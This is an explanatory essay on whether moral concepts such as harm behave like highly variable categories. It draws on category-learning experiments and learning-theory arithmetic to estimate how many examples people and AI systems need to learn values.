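# Are human values high-variability categories, and what would that mean for learning them?

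## What does it mean to call a value a highly variable category?

In psychology, a category is a set of things that people group under one concept, such as dogs, chairs or harmful acts. For more than half a century, psychologists have studied how people learn categories from examples. They have paid particular attention to how much a category's members differ from one another, because this variability seems to affect both how hard the category is to learn and where learners draw its boundary. Most of this work concerns ordinary or artificial categories, such as animals and dot patterns, and it is much less clear whether the findings apply to moral concepts such as harm and fairness. The question now matters in practice because companies that build AI systems try to teach them what people value, and do much of that teaching by example.

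A child learning the word "dog" might have met only chihuahuas. Each one is an exemplar, a particular member of the category that the learner has encountered. All of them were tiny, with big ears and a shrill bark, so the child has had no way to tell which of these features make them dogs and which make them chihuahuas. If the child then meets a Great Dane as tall as they are and judges by size, they have more reason to call it a small horse than a dog.

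A similarity space can illustrate the child's trouble. It is a set of points with a measure of distance between them, where things that a learner treats as alike lie close together. A concept is a region of the space. The paper *Vagueness* sets out this approach, following the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. In the child's space, the chihuahuas are close together, the neighbour's cat is nearby and the Great Dane is far away. If the child starts to attend to barking and sniffing and gives less weight to size, the Great Dane moves closer to the chihuahuas and the cat moves further away. So how varied a category is depends on which features the learner compares.

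The chihuahua case comes from *The role of variability* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2022), which announced a review of more than 150 studies. That review, *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022), concluded that varied examples make learning harder at first but eventually make the learner better at new cases. This finding is about how varied the examples are, which can differ from how varied the category is. Dogs are a varied category even if a child is shown only chihuahuas. The review also counted at least four meanings of "variability", including the number of different examples and the scheduling of practice, and nobody had compared the four directly.

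Harm is also a highly variable category. Most people would call it harmful to punch a stranger, talk a widow into a fraudulent loan, spread a humiliating rumour about a classmate, or withhold a medicine that a patient needs, yet these cases have almost no visible features in common. The punch takes a second and leaves a bruise, while the loan does its damage over years and leaves no physical mark. The victim of the rumour may never hear it, and a nurse can withhold medicine by doing nothing. A learner who had met only punches would be like the child who had met only chihuahuas, and perhaps worse off, since a Great Dane also has four legs and barks.

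### Spread, subtypes and disagreement

To call harm "highly variable" on the strength of these four cases is to run together several properties that need separate names.

A category's spread is how far apart its members lie in a given space of features. One could measure it as the average distance between two members picked at random. Bullying, for example, has a wide spread in severity because it includes both a single shove in a school corridor and a year of daily beatings.

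A category's number of subtypes is how many distinct kinds of member it has. Harm, for example, includes injury, fraud and humiliation, and a learner who knows all about injury may still not know that fraud is also a kind of harm.

Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, made a similar distinction, arguing that psychology's concepts of harm have expanded outward, to new kinds of case, and downward, to milder ones. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, give examples of both. "Bullying" once referred to the schoolyard and now extends to offices and the internet, which adds subtypes. "Trauma" has come to include distress at what happened to somebody else, which adds milder cases and so mostly increases spread. Subtypes and spread often grow together, because a new subtype is usually fairly different from the old ones.

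Disagreement is how much people differ on which cases belong to the category. For example, one person might call a cutting joke at a colleague's expense bullying, while another might call it rough humour. McGrath and Haslam built their scale to measure something close to this disagreement. They wrote short descriptions of incidents, kept ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, and asked people to rate on a six-point scale how much they agreed that each incident was an example. Someone who accepts more of the incidents has a broader concept.

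Two raters can disagree about that joke for different reasons. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, distinguish people who apply different criteria from people who apply the same criterion with different thresholds. One rater may think that bullying requires an intention to hurt, while the other considers only whether the joke did hurt. Or both may consider the hurt but disagree about how much is enough.

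Spread, number of subtypes and disagreement can vary independently. Cheating at cards has many subtypes (marking the deck, peeking, dealing from the bottom, signalling to a partner), but they are similar to one another and hardly anybody disputes that they are cheating. Lying about one's age has a single subtype with a fair spread, from the guest who takes off two years at a party to the adult who poses as a child online. Cases of withdrawing life support from patients who will never wake up closely resemble one another, yet people disagree bitterly over whether the act is a killing.

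People also disagree about concepts that have nothing to do with morality. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for common words and estimated how many versions of each concept exist among people. Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that two people picked at random have about a 12 per cent chance of sharing the same concept of a penguin. People differ, for instance, on whether penguins are heavy. The team found still more variation for the names of politicians. Two people who disagree about what penguins are like could still pick out the same birds at the zoo, so this isn't quite disagreement about membership. Even so, it should make one wary of assuming that only moral concepts vary from person to person.

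Variation within one person's concept affects teaching differently from disagreement between people. More examples from a teacher whose concept of harm is settled but covers widely varied cases should bring a learner closer to that concept. If ten teachers disagree about what counts as harm, more examples from all of them will add contradictory labels, and somebody has to decide whose concept the learner should learn.

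### Teaching a value to a machine

Value learning means getting a machine to infer what people value from their judgements, choices, examples or instructions. Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum whose wiki entry *Value Learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey in 2011. Dewey proposed giving a machine many candidate accounts of what is worth pursuing, each with a probability that the machine would update from experience.

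The case for teaching a machine values by example, instead of writing them down, resembles the case for teaching it to recognize images that way. Nobody can write a formal rule that identifies cats in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it using labeled pictures. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) asked whether a machine could learn values the same way, from outcomes labeled good or bad. Today's developers combine examples with instructions by describing the values they want in a document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, and then training the model on responses that fit it.

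A learner's sample needs are the number of examples it requires to reach a stated accuracy, such as how many labelled acts a machine must see before it agrees with its teacher on 95 of the next 100. That number depends on where the next 100 come from. A machine that has learned from playground fights may do well on more playground fights and fail on cases about loans. An early forum post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, criticized the proposals of its day for needing huge amounts of labelled data to specify "good stuff", although people learn from far fewer examples.

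Treating a value such as harm as a category assumes that it has a boundary, with harmful acts inside and everything else outside, and that learning the value means finding that boundary. The best-known warning about this comes from *Magical Categories*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk. He imagined a machine trained on pictures labeled as smiles or as non-smiles, the latter including frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The machine later encounters a microscopic smiley face built out of molecules. Whether it classifies this as a smile or not, its choice is consistent with every label it has received. Any finite set of labels leaves the same kind of ambiguity. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side, and every way of sorting them into two piles is a possible concept.

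Yudkowsky's argument is about why a category's boundary is hard to convey, not how much its members vary. It would apply even if the smiles in his training set were all nearly alike. On his account, people exclude the molecular smile because of many other things they care about, none of which appears in the photographs. Someone could accept this and still doubt that harm is unusually varied, or could think harm is enormously varied and doubt that its boundary is so hard to convey.

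The boundary picture also leaves out degrees. A shove and a shooting both fall inside "harm", and a machine that knew only this would know dangerously little, because it couldn't tell which was worse. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) includes degrees by treating a value as an outcome paired with a number for how much the person cares about it.

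Treating values as categories also leaves out the trade-offs between them. A doctor who gives a patient a bleak prognosis may know exactly what counts as honest and what counts as cruel, and still not know which consideration should give way. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines a value as a function that takes a situation and a set of possible actions and picks one of the actions. It tests a model's values in situations where two of them recommend different things. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes experiments with a 26-clause constitution covering ten values, in which some clauses rank one value above another. The experiments also use requests that put honesty against helpfulness, or privacy against autonomy, without naming either value. A machine could draw every category boundary correctly and still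 fail such a test. Findings about categories therefore apply to one part of value learning, recognising which value a case involves.

Distance on a map may also be the wrong way to think about a concept like harm. Hampton, a psychologist who writes about everyday concepts, accepts that similarity may hold many of them together but suggests that others, including abstract ones, have a different basis. If harm is one of those, its spread in a similarity space may explain little about how people learn it.

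### The argument in three steps

With those limits in place, the argument that values are hard to learn because they are varied goes like this:

1. Learners need more examples for a varied category than for a uniform one, and they draw its boundary differently.
2. Moral concepts such as harm and fairness are highly varied categories.
3. So people and machines need more examples to learn a value than to learn an ordinary category, and they will extend the value to new cases in wrong ways that one could predict from its variety.

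The claim about learning in general would be false if people or machines learned a varied category as accurately as a uniform one from the same number of examples, or if spread made no regular difference to how they classified cases between the two. *The Rational Model and Category Variability* cites some evidence that varied categories are harder to acquire. The leading theories make opposite predictions about the cases in between. Stewart and Chater (2002), in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, consider a case exactly halfway between the nearest members of a uniform category and a varied one. In an exemplar model, a learner classifies the case by its similarity to remembered members, so it goes to the uniform category, whose other members are also close by. In a distributional model, a learner estimates each category's average and spread and picks the category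 more likely to have produced the case, which favours the varied one. Psychologists call a tendency to favour the varied category the category variability effect. Predicting how a learner will extend the concept of harm to new cases therefore requires knowing which of these models describes the learner.

The claim that moral concepts are highly varied is true only if they vary more than ordinary categories do. Ordinary categories can also be varied, since tools include hammers, thermometers and spreadsheets, and nobody appears to have measured the two kinds on the same scale. The claim would also be false if people making moral judgements treat the punch, the loan, the rumour and the withheld medicine as similar. They may well do so, because in each case one party leaves another worse off, and a learner who compared acts on that pattern would find little variation. If moral concepts vary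 only in the sense that people disagree about them, experiments on how much a category's examples vary have no direct bearing on them.

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion about values could still be false, because it assumes that a learner meets each value without any other relevant knowledge. de Font-Reaulx points out that he has never had occasion to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet he is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, doesn't want one either. People value many things for what they lead to. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. If someone counts a bout of flu as a loss of 100 points and believes that a vaccine cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 5, vaccination is worth 15 points to them. A machine could work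 this out without any examples about vaccines.

This may not greatly reduce the number of examples a machine needs. It works best for things people want as a means to something else. A machine cannot use it to determine whether humiliation is a harm when the victim's health, money and prospects are unaffected, so the machine needs examples or some other source for that.

The prediction that mistakes will be regular could fail separately, if the mistakes come from accidents of training. In an old parable that both Yudkowsky and Soares retell, engineers train a network to spot tanks hidden among trees, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the tanks were photographed on cloudy days. The engineers could not have predicted this mistake by measuring how varied tanks are.

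## How many examples should a variable category need?

Part of the claim that varied categories take more examples to learn follows from arithmetic. How many more depends on the kind of variability, because wide spread, many subtypes and disagreement each leave the learner with something different to find out. The calculations all assume that the learner's examples come at random from the same source as the cases it will face later. That assumption fails for a child who meets only chihuahuas, and meeting more of them won't teach the child what other dogs are like.

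### Spread

Suppose a learner wants to estimate how severe bullying typically is from incidents that a teacher has scored from 0 to 100. The average score of those incidents will typically miss the true average by roughly the category's spread (its standard deviation, or roughly how far a typical member lies from the average) divided by the square root of the number of incidents. If the spread is 10 points, 25 incidents give an average that is typically off by 2. If the spread is three times as large, at 30 points, the same 25 incidents give an error of 6, and the learner needs nine times as many incidents, or 225, to reduce it to 2.

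*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) notes that this square-root rate holds for almost any model with a fixed number of quantities to estimate and more data points than quantities.

The learner needs nine times as many examples only if it must get the average right to within a fixed number of points. How precise it has to be depends on how close the next category is. Suppose it draws the boundary between bullying and rough joking halfway between their averages. An error of 6 points in one average moves the boundary by 3, which hardly matters if the averages are 60 points apart but matters a good deal if they are 15 apart. Stretching both categories and the gap between them by the same factor doesn't change how many examples the learner needs.

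A learner who fits a distributional model also has to estimate the category's spread, which doesn't get harder as the spread grows. For a bell-shaped category, about 50 examples typically bring the estimate to within 10 per cent, whether the spread is 10 points or 30.

The same square-root law applies to estimating how many people agree with a label, with raters in place of incidents. If 70 per cent of people would call a cutting joke bullying, it takes about 21 ratings for the gap between that majority and an even split to be twice the standard error. If only 55 per cent would, it takes about 400, and those ratings show only what most people think about that one joke.

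### Subtypes the learner has not met

Suppose a category has K equally common subtypes. The chance that one example misses a given subtype is 1 − 1/K, so the chance that n examples all miss it is (1 − 1/K)^n. This is also the expected share of future cases from subtypes the learner has never met. Getting that share below 5 per cent takes 14 examples if there are 5 subtypes and 299 if there are 100. The number of examples needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of subtypes, at about three examples for each.

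Hutter derives the formula for about the simplest learner possible, which stores every labelled case and fails on any kind of case it hasn't stored. A real learner may do better on new subtypes, since it may guess correctly that a new kind of cruelty is harmful, but worse on familiar ones, since a single case of fraud may not be enough for it to recognize the next.

Some subtypes are much rarer than others. The expected unseen share after n examples is then the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all subtypes, where p is each subtype's share of cases. Suppose 60 per cent of the harmful acts at a school are insults, 20 per cent are shoves, 10 per cent thefts, 6 per cent threats and 4 per cent blackmail. Getting the unseen share below 5 per cent takes 20 examples, not many more than the 14 needed for five equally common subtypes. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 47, compared with 21, because most new examples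 are insults and shoves, which the learner has already seen many times.

The gap becomes enormous when there are infinitely many rare subtypes. Word frequencies in text roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α) for some positive α. Hutter shows that the storing learner's error then falls only as n^(−α/(1+α)), where n is the number of examples. If α is 1, so that the tenth most common subtype is a hundredth as common as the first, halving the error takes four times as many examples. If α is 0.1, it takes about 2,000 times as many. With 100 equally common subtypes, by contrast, every 69 additional examples halve the unseen share. Finding out which α, if any, describes real harmful acts would require counting them.

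A learner can estimate the unseen share without knowing how many subtypes exist. The Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of examples that are the only one of their subtype by the total number of examples. If 30 out of 200 labelled harmful acts are the only one of their subtype, about 15 per cent of future cases will belong to subtypes the learner hasn't seen. The method works because each act can be treated as a new case for a learner who has seen only the other 199, and exactly 30 of the acts would belong to a subtype that learner hadn't seen.

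On average, the Good-Turing estimate is very accurate. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give a bound on its bias that comes to less than one percentage point for 200 examples. A single estimate can be further off by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts the method to language models' training data, cites a worst-case guarantee that with 10,000 examples the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth at least 95 per cent of the time. With 200 examples, the guaranteed margin is 36 points, which is too wide to be useful, although the estimate will usually be much closer than that.

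A more awkward limitation of the method, for a concept like harm, is that someone has to sort the acts into subtypes first. Someone who separates loan fraud from fake charities will find more subtypes with only one example than someone who counts all fraud as one subtype, and so will get a higher estimate from the same 200 acts.

### What to do with a case that is one of a kind

Suppose a learner's examples of harm include only one of a nurse withholding a medicine. Similar cases may come up again, or the example may be a one-off or a labelling mistake. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner cannot tell which from a single example and often does best to memorize all such examples.

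In Feldman's model, each category is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from near and far, and the learner doesn't know in advance which ones are common. The learner has memorized an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong without that training. Among n examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases will often appear exactly once. Memorizing that example improves the learner's accuracy on about 1/n of future cases, and memorizing an outlier by mistake does little harm. Each gain is small, but the gains add up in a category with a long tail of rare subpopulations.

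Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner. If there were ten equally common labels, the best possible learner's error rate would be about 15 per cent.

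Evidence from image recognition and privacy research fits this account. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified examples that networks had memorized in standard image collections, and found that removing them from the training data made the networks significantly less accurate. Some training methods protect personal data by preventing a network from memorizing individual labels. On a standard test of reading house numbers in photographs, one such method reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.8 per cent for ordinary training.

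If an annotator mislabels the only case of its kind, the same reasoning implies that a learner taught values by example should believe the label. A mistake about a common kind of case does less damage because the other examples of that kind outweigh it.

Feldman's argument applies only when the learner cannot work out a case's label from the other examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds it unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets. Memorized cases may also be more useful than they are in Feldman's model. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a learner can combine what it has memorized about separate rare features. If so, it wouldn't need an example of every combination.

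### Why a few examples can be enough

People often learn a new kind of object from one or two examples, which seems hard to reconcile with needing 299. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) tried to explain how in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. They took an image-recognition network that had already learned 1,000 categories and represented each picture as a point in a similarity space, using the activity in the network's last hidden layer. They tested 1,000 new categories, such as coatis and numbats, two at a time. Their learner averaged the points for the examples of each category and assigned a new picture to the category with the nearer average. It was right 92.0 per cent of the time after one example of each category and 98.6 per cent after five, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

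They also derived a formula that predicts the error rate for each pair. Suppose that the learner has n examples each of dogs and horses and now sees a new dog. Its chance of a mistake depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, whose main terms are:

SNR = ½ (S + B/n) / √( 1/(Dn) + W/n + V )

A ratio of 0 means that the learner is wrong half the time. At 1 it is wrong 16 per cent of the time, and at 2 about 2 per cent. The letters stand for these quantities:

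- S is the squared distance between the centres of the two categories, divided by the squared radius of the dogs. The radius is the typical distance of a dog from the centre of its category, so it is a measure of spread.
- B is the squared radius of the horses divided by that of the dogs, minus 1. It is negative when dogs vary more than horses.
- D is the number of dimensions over which dogs vary substantially. One squares the dogs' total variance and divides by the sum of the squared variances along each direction, so ten equal directions give 10 and a single dominant direction gives a number close to 1.
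- V is the overlap, which measures how much of the dogs' variation runs along the line between the two centres. It works out as S times the share of their variance that lies on that line. W is the corresponding quantity for horses.

Spread increases the number of examples needed more here than it did for estimating an average. If both categories double in radius while their centres stay put, S falls to a quarter. When 1/(Dn) is the main source of noise, making up for that takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for estimating an average. This is because spread affects both the examples the learner averages and the new case it has to classify.

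Spreading variation over more dimensions has the opposite effect. Suppose two equally varied categories have centres half a radius apart and, for simplicity, vary in different directions and not at all along the line between their centres. If each varies over 5 dimensions, the formula gives an error rate of 19 per cent after ten examples. If the same total variation is spread over 50 dimensions, the error rate is about 0.3 per cent. To do as well in 5 dimensions, the learner would need 100 examples.

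Surprisingly, a category that varies in more ways can be easier to learn from a few examples. If dogs varied only in size, a learner whose one example was a chihuahua would find a Great Dane extremely far from it. If the same amount of variation is divided among size, coat, colour, ears, gait and dozens of other features, each dog is slightly unusual in many ways, and two dogs are rarely unusual in the same ways. New dogs are then all about the same distance from the example, so chance differences between dogs no longer obscure the distance between dogs and horses. The advantage fades with many examples, because averaging them removes the same noise. *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2021) proves the related result that a simple rule can learn from a few examples if the space has enough dimensions and the category's members aren't too concentrated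 within it.

The benefit also depends on how the learner works. Sorscher and colleagues compared their averaging learner with a simple exemplar model, which gives a new case the label of the single most similar example. The exemplar model needed about e^(D/10) examples to overtake the averaging learner, where D is the number of dimensions over which categories vary. That is about 33 examples for the roughly 35 dimensions in their network, and more than 22,000 for 100 dimensions.

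### Variation in the wrong direction

V is the only source of noise in the formula that isn't divided by n, so more examples don't reduce it. In the 50-dimension case, suppose that a tenth of each category's variance now lies along the line between the centres and the rest is spread evenly over the other dimensions. The error rate after ten examples rises from 0.3 per cent to about 24 per cent, and unlimited examples would only bring it down to 21 per cent. With unlimited examples, the learner knows exactly where both centres are, but many members of one category are closer to the centre of the other. Kishida's review of the theory, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, locates the point where overlap overtakes sampling noise as the main problem, which in this case is after about one example.

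*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different theory, about learners who face many related tasks. In this theory, too, the effect of dimension shrinks as examples accumulate, but noise along the directions that matter leaves an error that more examples can't remove.

A more sophisticated learner can do better. If dogs and horses also differ in a feature that varies little within either category, such as foot shape, the learner can base its boundary on that feature and ignore size. Unlike the simple averaging learner, it uses information about which features vary, so it needs enough examples to find that out. If its similarity space contains no such feature, a better boundary won't help, and the learner needs different features.

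Harm probably has some of this problem. A joke that humiliates someone and a joke among friends can use the same words, so a learner that compares wording would find that harmful jokes differ from each other in the same ways they differ from harmless ones. A learner that considered how the target felt might easily tell them apart.

When examples are few, the B term makes mistakes more common for one category than for the other. Suppose that dogs have twice the radius of horses and that the centres are again half a dog radius apart. After three examples of each, S + B/n is zero, so the learner does no better than chance on dogs, and with fewer examples it does worse than chance. The average of a few varied examples tends to be far from the true centre, so new dogs often lie closer to the average of the horses. Sorscher and colleagues found large asymmetries of this kind in real pictures. After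 one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, their learner recognized 87 per cent of the prairie gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos when telling the two apart.

How much each term matters depends on the system. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, estimated the same quantities from brain scans. They found that differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex came from the distance between centres, while differences between layers of artificial networks came mostly from the number of dimensions.

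The accuracy figures also may not apply to values. Sorscher and colleagues tested only specific categories, such as wildebeest, and left out broad ones such as mammals and abstract ones such as "pet". Harm is both broad and abstract, so it resembles the excluded categories more than the tested ones.

### When a simple rule covers the category

The numbers 2, 48 and 9,316 are far apart, but someone who suspects that the category is "even numbers" would need only a few more examples to be fairly confident. A learner looking for a rule has to eliminate wrong rules, and a wide spread among the examples doesn't make that harder.

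Suppose that a learner starts with 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct, and sees random cases labelled as inside or outside the category. A rule that gets more than 5 per cent of cases wrong has less than a 95 per cent chance of fitting each example. After 194 examples, the chance that any such rule remains is below 5 per cent, however spread out the category is. Starting with a million candidates raises the number of examples only to 328. With 1,000 candidates, a teacher who could choose each example to eliminate half of the remaining rules would need only ten.

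Varied examples can even speed up learning. A learner who has seen only punches can't rule out that the category means "hitting", "touching someone" or "leaving a bruise", and the size principle would lead it to favour the narrowest of these. Adding a fraudulent loan to the examples rules out all three.

People can pick up some rules from a single example, though not reliably. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) showed 25 people a row of three pictures that followed a rule, such as "all the same shape", and asked which of two new rows followed the same rule. Participants chose correctly about 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

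Rules can also come in layers. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied artificial data in which each category expands into a pair of features, each of those expands into a pair of simpler ones, and so on. With 25 categories, 25 possible expansions at each step and two layers, there are 390,625 possible cases, and a network that infers the rules needs on the order of 15,600 examples. With three layers there are about 150 billion possible cases, but the network needs only about 390,000 examples, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny fraction of the category. When some of the expansions are rare, however, the last part of learning slows to the rate Hutter found for the learner that only stores cases.

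The learner also has to be able to represent the right rule. When Sorscher and colleagues gave their learner raw pixels or the output of an untrained network, its accuracy fell to between about 50 and 65 per cent. The pictures were as varied as before, but the learner had the wrong features for comparing them.

A description can partly replace examples. Sorscher and colleagues also built category centres from names alone, by taking points from a model trained on text and mapping them into the space of pictures. These centres gave 93.4 per cent accuracy on the new categories, slightly higher than centres built from one picture of each.

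A rule for harm such as "leaving someone worse off" would also need exceptions, since it would otherwise count beating a rival for a job as harm. If a learner can't derive these exceptions from another rule, it has to encounter each one separately, as it would a rare subtype.

### What each kind of variability costs

| Change to the category | Effect on the number of examples needed |
|---|---|
| Spread doubles, and the learner needs the average to a fixed precision | 4 times as many |
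| Spread of two categories doubles, and the learner must tell them apart from a few examples in many dimensions | About 16 times as many |
| The number of equally common subtypes doubles | About twice as many |
| Subtypes follow a Zipf distribution, and the learner must halve its error | 4 times as many if α is 1, about 2,000 times as many if α is 0.1 |
| The same variation spreads over twice as many dimensions | About half as many, while examples are few |
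| Much of the variation runs towards the neighbouring category | No number is enough for a learner that only compares averages |
| The number of candidate rules doubles (in the example with 1,000) | About 14 more |

A category takes many examples to learn when it has many rare subtypes that no rule connects, because the learner has to see examples of each one. The variety of harmful acts therefore doesn't by itself mean that harm takes many examples to learn. When a category's members vary in ways that make them resemble members of neighbouring categories, the learner needs better features rather than more examples.

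## Do people need more examples to learn a variable category?

The arithmetic so far describes idealized learners, which average their examples, store them or test rules against them. Psychologists have studied how people learn categories for more than fifty years, but most of their experiments tested whether varied examples teach a category better than uniform ones, rather than whether variable categories take more examples to learn. A child might learn "dog" better from ten dogs of different breeds than from ten chihuahuas, even if "dog" is harder to learn than a uniform category such as "chihuahua".

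Experimenters make examples more varied in two ways, as the psychologist Thomas Gorman explains in a dissertation on varied training. Some show a larger number of different examples, each less often. Others keep the number the same but choose examples that differ more from one another.

### The dot-pattern experiments

The classic experiments used patterns of dots. An experimenter scatters a few dots on a grid (nine in a recent version) to make a prototype, the central pattern of a category. The experimenter then makes each member of the category by moving every dot in the prototype a random distance in a random direction. Members look nearly alike if the shifts are small, but are hard to recognize as related if the shifts are large. Participants see one pattern at a time, guess which category it belongs to and find out whether they were right.

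In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Posner and Keele (1968) trained some people on patterns close to the prototypes and others on more varied patterns, further from the prototypes. The group trained on the more varied patterns was better at classifying new, highly distorted ones. Participants also found the prototypes, which they had never seen, easier to classify than other new patterns from the same categories. This suggested that people extract something like an average from their examples.

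Homa and Vosburgh (1976), in *Category Breadth and the Abstraction of Prototypical Information*, compared learning from examples that were all close to the prototype with learning from a mixture of near and distant ones. People classified new patterns better after learning from the mixture if they had seen many examples of a category, but the close examples worked better if they had seen only three. This suggests that people need enough examples of a category to benefit from variety.

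### What happened when everyone got the same practice

In Posner and Keele's experiment, each participant trained until they reached a set level of accuracy. People learning from varied patterns tended to take longer to reach it, so they had more practice before the test. That extra practice, rather than the variety, could explain why they did better.

In *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition*, Bowman and Zeithamova (2020) used six conditions to separate the effect of the number of different examples from the effect of how close those examples were to the category's average. The examples were cartoon animals whose features each came in two versions, and people in the varied and uniform groups had the same number of training trials. People who trained on examples close to the average were better at classifying new animals, while the number of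 different examples had little effect. Bowman and Zeithamova reported two further experiments in 2023. Close examples again worked better, even for the new cases furthest from the average, and in the second experiment nearly half of the people who trained on distant examples did no better than chance.

Hu and Nosofsky (2024) went back to dot patterns in *High-variability training does not enhance generalization in the prototype-distortion paradigm*. They trained 304 students on three categories for 270 trials, without ever repeating a pattern, so that everyone saw about 90 examples of each category. The groups differed only in how far the dots had moved from the prototype. Gorman (2024), in *Combined Experiments*, tabulated their accuracy on new patterns, where guessing would give 33 per cent:

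| Training patterns | New patterns, small shifts | New patterns, medium shifts | New patterns, large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 87% | 77% | 64% |
| Medium shifts | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| A mixture | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| Large shifts | 64% | 59% | 51% |

Students who had trained on small shifts did best, or nearly tied for best, on every kind of new pattern, including patterns far more distorted than any they had seen. Gorman also reports an unpublished pilot study with 146 students, in which the training groups ranked in the same order. In the pilot, accuracy on the most distorted new patterns was 53 per cent after training on small shifts and 40 per cent after training on large ones.

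Unequal practice may not fully explain the reversal. Gorman points out that Posner and Keele's prototypes were recognizable shapes, such as a triangle or the letter M, while Hu and Nosofsky's were random. A participant who realizes that a category consists of messy Ms has a rule to apply, which a random prototype doesn't provide. Very messy examples may help that participant by showing how messy the Ms can be.

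### How much harder is a varied category?

Hu and Nosofsky's results also provide evidence about varied categories, as opposed to varied examples. One can treat the small-shift patterns as members of uniform categories and the large-shift patterns as members of varied ones. After the same number of examples, each group's accuracy on new patterns like those it had trained on was 87 per cent for the uniform categories, 69 per cent for those in between and 51 per cent for the varied ones.

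People did learn the varied categories less well from the same number of examples, but most of the 36-point gap arose because large-shift patterns are harder to classify. A heavily distorted member of one category can resemble members of another. Even students who trained on small shifts fell from 87 to 64 per cent when they moved to the large-shift patterns, which accounts for 23 points. The other 13 points are the difference between these students and those who trained on large-shift patterns, and only those 13 points show how much worse people learned from scattered examples. More examples might reduce that difference, but they can't remove the overlap between categories.

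How many more examples people would need is unknown, because training ended for everyone after 270 trials. In Gorman's reanalysis of the data, *Hu & Nosofsky 2024* (2024), 73 of the 77 students in the small-shift group were right more than 70 per cent of the time by the end, compared with 17 of the 75 in the large-shift group.

Even a 13-point drop is larger than averaging would predict. Suppose that small-shift patterns lie 4 units from their prototype and large-shift patterns lie 8. The average of 90 examples would typically miss the prototype by about 0.4 units for small-shift patterns and 0.8 for large-shift ones. Both errors are tiny compared with the 8 units between the prototype and a highly distorted new pattern, so a learner who averaged every example perfectly would do almost equally well after either kind of training.

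People evidently don't do this. One reason may be that the dots aren't labeled, so a viewer has to guess which dot in one pattern corresponds to which in the next, and large shifts make that harder. Another is that people may compare a new pattern with the examples they remember, as in an exemplar model. Hu and Nosofsky found that such a model reproduced the main features of their results.

Examples near the centre of a category can help an exemplar learner more than distant ones do, even with cases far from the centre. When patterns scatter in many independent directions, the squared distance between two of them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the prototype. A new pattern 8 units from the prototype is then about √(64 + 16) = 8.9 units from a remembered example that lies 4 units out, and about √(64 + 64) = 11.3 units from one that lies 8 units out. Nearly all the distant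 examples lie in other directions from the prototype, so being further out doesn't bring them closer to the new pattern. If another category's prototype is 10 units from this one, its examples are on average 4.5 units further from the new pattern than the right category's examples after small-shift training, but only 3.8 units further after large-shift training.

Varied training may still help people who manage to learn from it. When Gorman looked only at students who had reached more than 50 or 70 per cent accuracy in training, the groups with more varied training matched or beat the small-shift group on the most distorted new patterns. This comparison is biased towards varied training, because the 70 per cent cut-off keeps almost everybody in the small-shift group but less than a quarter of the large-shift group, and those who remained in the large-shift group were probably its most able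 or most motivated members. Still, the result fits the first experiment in Bowman and Zeithamova's 2023 study, where people who trained on distant examples were less likely to rely on the category's average, except when training lasted longer.

### Does it help to see more different examples?

With dot patterns, a few examples seen many times can work as well as many examples seen once. In *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, Hu and Nosofsky (2022) gave 89 students 225 training trials each. One group saw the same five patterns per category fifteen times each, while the other saw 75 different patterns per category once each. The two groups scored 73 and 72 per cent on the most distorted new patterns, and both scored 82 per cent on moderately distorted ones. The only clear difference was on the patterns from training, where the group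 that saw repeated patterns scored 91 per cent and the other group scored 84.

Seeing fifteen times as many different examples therefore did not help with new cases. This makes it harder to estimate how many examples people need, because 75 lessons may require 75 examples or only five.

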